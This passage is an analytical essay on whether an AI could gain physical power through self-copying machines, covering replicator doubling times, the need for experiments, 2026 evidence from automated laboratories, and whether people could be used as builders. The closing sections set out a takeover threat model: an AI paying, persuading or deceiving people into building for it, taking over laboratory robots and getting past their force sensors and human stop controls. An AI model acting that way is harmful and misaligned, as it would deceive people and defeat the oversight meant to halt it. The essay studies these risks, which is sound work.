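An AI that knew everything about making microchips but controlled only one pair of robot arms might have to make hand tools first, then furnaces, then machine tools, and so on for centuries. If the arms could eventually finish the job and stay in working order, chip-making would be part of the AI's wealth from the first day, because the time and resources needed to build the tools do not affect whether the task is possible.

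Deutsch leaves time out of the foundations of his theory, but he can still define "faster". He has two machines work side by side, with the first set up to disable the second as soon as its own job is done. If both jobs still get done, the second machine is faster, because it must have finished first.

A task could also include a deadline, much as Deutsch's hydrogen-to-gold task includes an energy limit. Copying a machine before a timer runs out would then be either possible or impossible, depending on the strength of materials, the speed of reactions and the removal of heat. No principle of constructor theory supplies those figures.

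The deadline matters a lot for a machine that copies itself. If a one-tonne replicator and all its copies kept copying themselves at the same rate, after 39 doublings they would weigh 2^39 tonnes, or about 550 billion, which is roughly the mass of carbon in all living things.

| Time per doubling | Example | Time for 39 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | *E. coli* at its fastest | 13 hours |
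| 1 day | Roughly the rate of fast-growing algae | 39 days |
| 1 year | The NASA group's proposed lunar factory | 39 years |
| 6 years | The most recent doubling of the world's robots | 234 years |

If the AI started with a thousand tonnes of replicators instead of one, it would cut only ten doublings from these totals.

The sum leaves out limits on resources. The tonne of bacteria in the first row would run out of food before it outweighed the living world, and machines would face limits too. The last doubling adds 275 billion tonnes. If each kilogram takes 18 million joules to make, about what a kilogram of dry plant matter releases when it burns, that doubling needs 5 × 10^21 joules, which is a third of the sunlight that reaches the Earth in a day, or less than a thousandth of what reaches it in a year. Replicators that doubled every year could get this energy from sunlight fairly easily.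 Daily doubling would require solar collectors over much of the planet, and doubling every 20 minutes would take 24 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth in that time.

Two estimates for automated industry are close to the third row. *The industrial explosion* argues that robot factories using current physical technology could copy themselves about once a year if AI did all the thinking. An interview in Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth* gives a similar figure, based on input-output tables. These tables record what each industry buys from every other, so they can be used to estimate how long an economy would take to double its equipment if labour were free.

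Both estimates assume that machines can already do the work people do now, so the 39 years would begin only after someone had built such machines. *The industrial explosion* calls its figure tentative and adds that advanced nanotechnology might make doubling faster. The six-year figure for today's robots is weak evidence for either faster or slower doubling, because it reflects how many robots people chose to buy.

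### Do new machines need many experiments?

An AI would also need time to acquire the knowledge. The forum post *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance* argues that nobody, however intelligent, could design a new kind of self-copying molecular machine that worked the first time. The designer would have to run experiments in very good laboratories, build prototypes and study how they failed. At present an AI would need people's help to do this, so the post concludes that people could delay such machines by years if they chose to.

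The post considers several ways around this. Engineers sometimes design a complicated circuit board that works first time, but they use chips that others have tested thoroughly, and molecular machinery has no such catalogue of tested parts. The AI might simulate everything, since physicists know the relevant laws very well. But an exact simulation of a large molecular system takes far too much computing, so scientists rely on approximations that they check by experiment. The AI might also start from living cells, which already copy themselves, but getting them to work together as a network that could run complex software would be a large research project of its own.

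Yudkowsky replied that the same reasoning would have failed badly in 2008. People told him then that even a superintelligence could not work out how a chain of amino acids folds into the shape of a protein. AlphaFold 2, an AI system far short of superintelligence, has since predicted the shapes of a great many proteins. Yudkowsky thinks a designer's problem is easier, because a designer can choose unusual proteins that fold especially predictably.

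This is a good answer to the claim that only an exact simulation will do. It is less convincing as evidence that an AI could skip experiments, because AlphaFold 2 learned from a large database of protein shapes that experimenters had spent decades measuring. Designers of rigid molecular machines have nothing comparable to learn from. Another participant pointed out that AlphaFold 2 is still unreliable for some parts of proteins, such as long loops, and that small errors add up in a design that has to work the first time.

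A simple calculation shows how much this depends on the error rate. Suppose a design relies on 100 untested guesses, and all of them have to be right:

```
each guess is 99% likely to be right                  37% chance that the design works
each guess is 99.9% likely to be right                90%
each guess is 99% likely, with an independent backup  99%
```

Several replies to the post amount to moving down this list. One participant argued that people need constant feedback from experiments because they make so many reasoning mistakes, and that a mind that made fewer could go much further between tests. The same participant suggested building in alternatives, so that most parts of a plan could fail without ruining it. But backups help this much only if they fail independently, and a single wrong assumption about chemistry could make both a part and its backup fail.

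Better approximations would also help. Density functional theory, which one reply mentions, estimates how electrons hold atoms together with far less computation than an exact calculation. A designer could use it on a few building blocks and then treat each block as a simple part, much as chip designers study one transistor closely before they draw a circuit with thousands.

The carbon placements in Ottawa suggest that such calculations are useful but limited. The calculated strengths of the two competing bonds differed by only 0.03 electronvolts, less than the usual error of such methods, so the team had to find out by experiment which would break. Calculation then helped them choose a stronger bond for the redesigned molecule.

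A passage from Drexler's book *Radical Abundance*, which one participant quoted, describes how engineers usually combine measurement and calculation. To find the strength of a particular grade of steel, engineers look it up or pull on a sample until it breaks, rather than calculating it from the laws of physics. They then use the measured value in many bridges and cars. Molecular machinery would probably also require a limited set of measurements followed by a great deal of calculation. A very capable AI could need far fewer experiments than people would, but it could hardly do without them for reactions that nobody has tried. The post's estimate of years is also a guess, since nobody knows how many measurements would be enough.

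### What AI systems had shown by late 2026

Calculation is no longer much of an obstacle. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49, for an average of under three dollars each. The researchers had first marked several more of its answers wrong, but then found the errors in their own solutions. Four of the problems came from electronic structure theory, which is used to estimate bond strengths.

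The only problem that no system solved was to find the equation behind a given curve, the reverse of what the other problems required. This is closer to what an experimenter faces when a result makes no sense. But it is weak evidence of a general weakness, because it is a single problem and Chandra and colleagues admit it was partly a play on words. They also point out that physicists reach a definite calculation only late in their work, after someone has chosen a question worth asking, and that in their experience AI systems are still poor at choosing such questions.

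*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) comes closer to the dispute by testing how well AI systems choose experiments. The system under test designed each experiment and interpreted the result, while a separate AI did the programming. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached a given score with 2.3 times less computing than the best human attempt on each task (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37). That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

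They also asked models to predict the results of 1,173 experiments. This matters to the dispute because nobody needs to run an experiment whose result they can already predict. The models' accuracy was about halfway between that of a naive guess and the best that random variation allows. Neither the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn had classified nor the human experts' submissions contained a component new to the literature.

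Neither study involved building anything. The experiments in *TasteVal* were all in machine learning and ran on a single processor, and scoring usually took less than ten minutes. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks this could be chance. Physical research often lacks a quick and reliable score. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) makes a similar contrast between mathematics, where checking an answer takes almost no resources, and biomedical research, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

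The speed of the tests themselves therefore matters a great deal. Suppose a new machine takes people 100 rounds of work, with a week of planning and a week of testing in each, and suppose the factor of 2.3 carries over from machine learning:

```
people plan and test              100 rounds × 2 weeks  =  200 weeks
AI plans almost instantly         100 rounds × 1 week   =  100 weeks
AI also needs fewer rounds         43 rounds × 1 week   =   43 weeks
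robots also test in a day          43 rounds × 1 day    =   43 days
```

The second line cannot fall below the time that the tests take, however clever the planning. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) reports that physical tests already take up most of the schedule in fields where experiments are slow and valuable. An AI could run many tests at once, but this helps less when each one depends on the result of the last.

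The A-Lab in Berkeley, an automated laboratory that makes and tests new materials, works through experiments about 100 times faster than a human researcher, according to *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026). When a rack jams or a sample spills, the robots stop and a graduate student gets a message. The lab's best-known paper, from 2023, needed a correction after other scientists questioned whether its materials were new.

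Some campaigns need few rounds. In *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents*, Takahara, Nishio and colleagues (2026) describe AI agents that learned to grow thin crystalline films of a battery material in 18 experiments. The agents tested conditions they predicted would fail as well as ones they predicted would work, and found that the best films grew between 650 and 690 °C. But the material was already known, and the equipment already suited it.

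A test at Google shows why even a good planner needs experimental results. 张 (2026) reports in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* that an AI running a liquid-handling robot identified a molecule as better at recognising the protein myoglobin, but a control experiment showed that the molecule did not recognise the protein at all. The AI then changed its design rules and did better in the next round.

These laboratories make samples, but a universal constructor would also have to make equipment. *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest thing to this in the 2026 evidence, a system at the University of Toronto. The system used GPT-6 Astra to build a simulated copy of a laboratory from photographs and to work out how the laboratory's robots should use the instruments. In one test, it prepared 96 samples for growing quantum dots, which are tiny crystals that glow, then moved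 them between machines and measured them. In another, it designed a holder it needed for some vials and printed it in plastic, and a robot arm lifted the holder from the printer and pressed it into place.

That is physical construction, but only of one simple part. People bought the robots, printer and instruments, prepared the starting chemicals, and approved the plan for the quantum dots. The AI's cycle of thinking, acting and looking was also too slow for the chemistry, so it had to save working procedures as ordinary programs and run those instead.

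The Toronto work gives evidence for both sides of the dispute over experiments. The AI measured how liquid moved through some tubes, then predicted when it would arrive under new pump settings to within 1.4 seconds, on runs of five to ten minutes, so a modest amount of measurement replaced many further trials. But the simulation could not place objects with millimetre accuracy, and delicate insertions worked only once the robot could sense the forces on its gripper. For one needle, even the cameras could not show the right depth, and a person had to help. The Ottawa team brings its surfaces together in steps 20 million times smaller than a millimetre, so the Toronto robots' skills are of little direct use for molecular construction.

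An AI that solves physics problems well may still be poor at laboratory work. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which AI systems that answered scientific questions well were not reliably good at laboratory work.

### Is humanity a universal constructor?

An AI that cannot yet build things by itself could ask people to build them, so it matters whether people are universal constructors. Deutsch guesses that they are not, because nobody can program people to carry out arbitrary instructions for an arbitrarily long time, as they may not want to. He does not think people are incapable of the work, and he presumes they could build a universal constructor.

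Deutsch imagines a message from space that contains instructions for a possible task, followed by the materials. To count as a universal constructor, humanity would have to do the task reliably and then be ready for the next message. The senders might threaten to destroy us or offer the secret of immortality. Deutsch doubts that either would be enough, because the message would also have to stop people from developing ideas that made them unwilling to obey later messages. The senders might instead trick people into making something that caused them to build a more straightforward universal constructor and then destroyed them, but he doubts that this would work reliably.

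An AI that relied on human industry would be in the position of those senders. It could pay, persuade or deceive people, but it would have to keep doing so while they learned more about what they were building. This limits what the AI could make, though less than Deutsch's answer might suggest. His standard is reliable obedience on every possible task, but an AI might need people to finish only one long project, so a trick that usually failed could still be enough if it worked once.

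People also do a great deal of work for others without being programmable. *The industrial explosion* describes a first stage of growth in which AI directs human workers, without any new robots, and argues that this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Most of those workers would presumably cooperate for ordinary wages, without threats or tricks.

Programmable robots remove the problem of consent, because a robot does what its controller programs it to do, whoever that is. Bai and colleagues cite tests on real robots in which GPT-6 Astra and other models followed unsafe instructions, and conclude that safety limits must not depend on the model refusing. Their own laboratory has speed limits, force sensors that stop the arms, and a separate control that lets a person halt everything. An AI that took over such robots would also have to get past these safeguards.

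If an AI controlled the robots, its wealth in Deutsch's sense would be whatever it already knew how to do with them, including any machines they could build. The middle reading of the claims about our atoms, in which machines convert much ordinary matter, would require the robots to have closure but not universality. No existing robots have closure, so even an AI that controlled every robot in the world would depend on people who could refuse to help.
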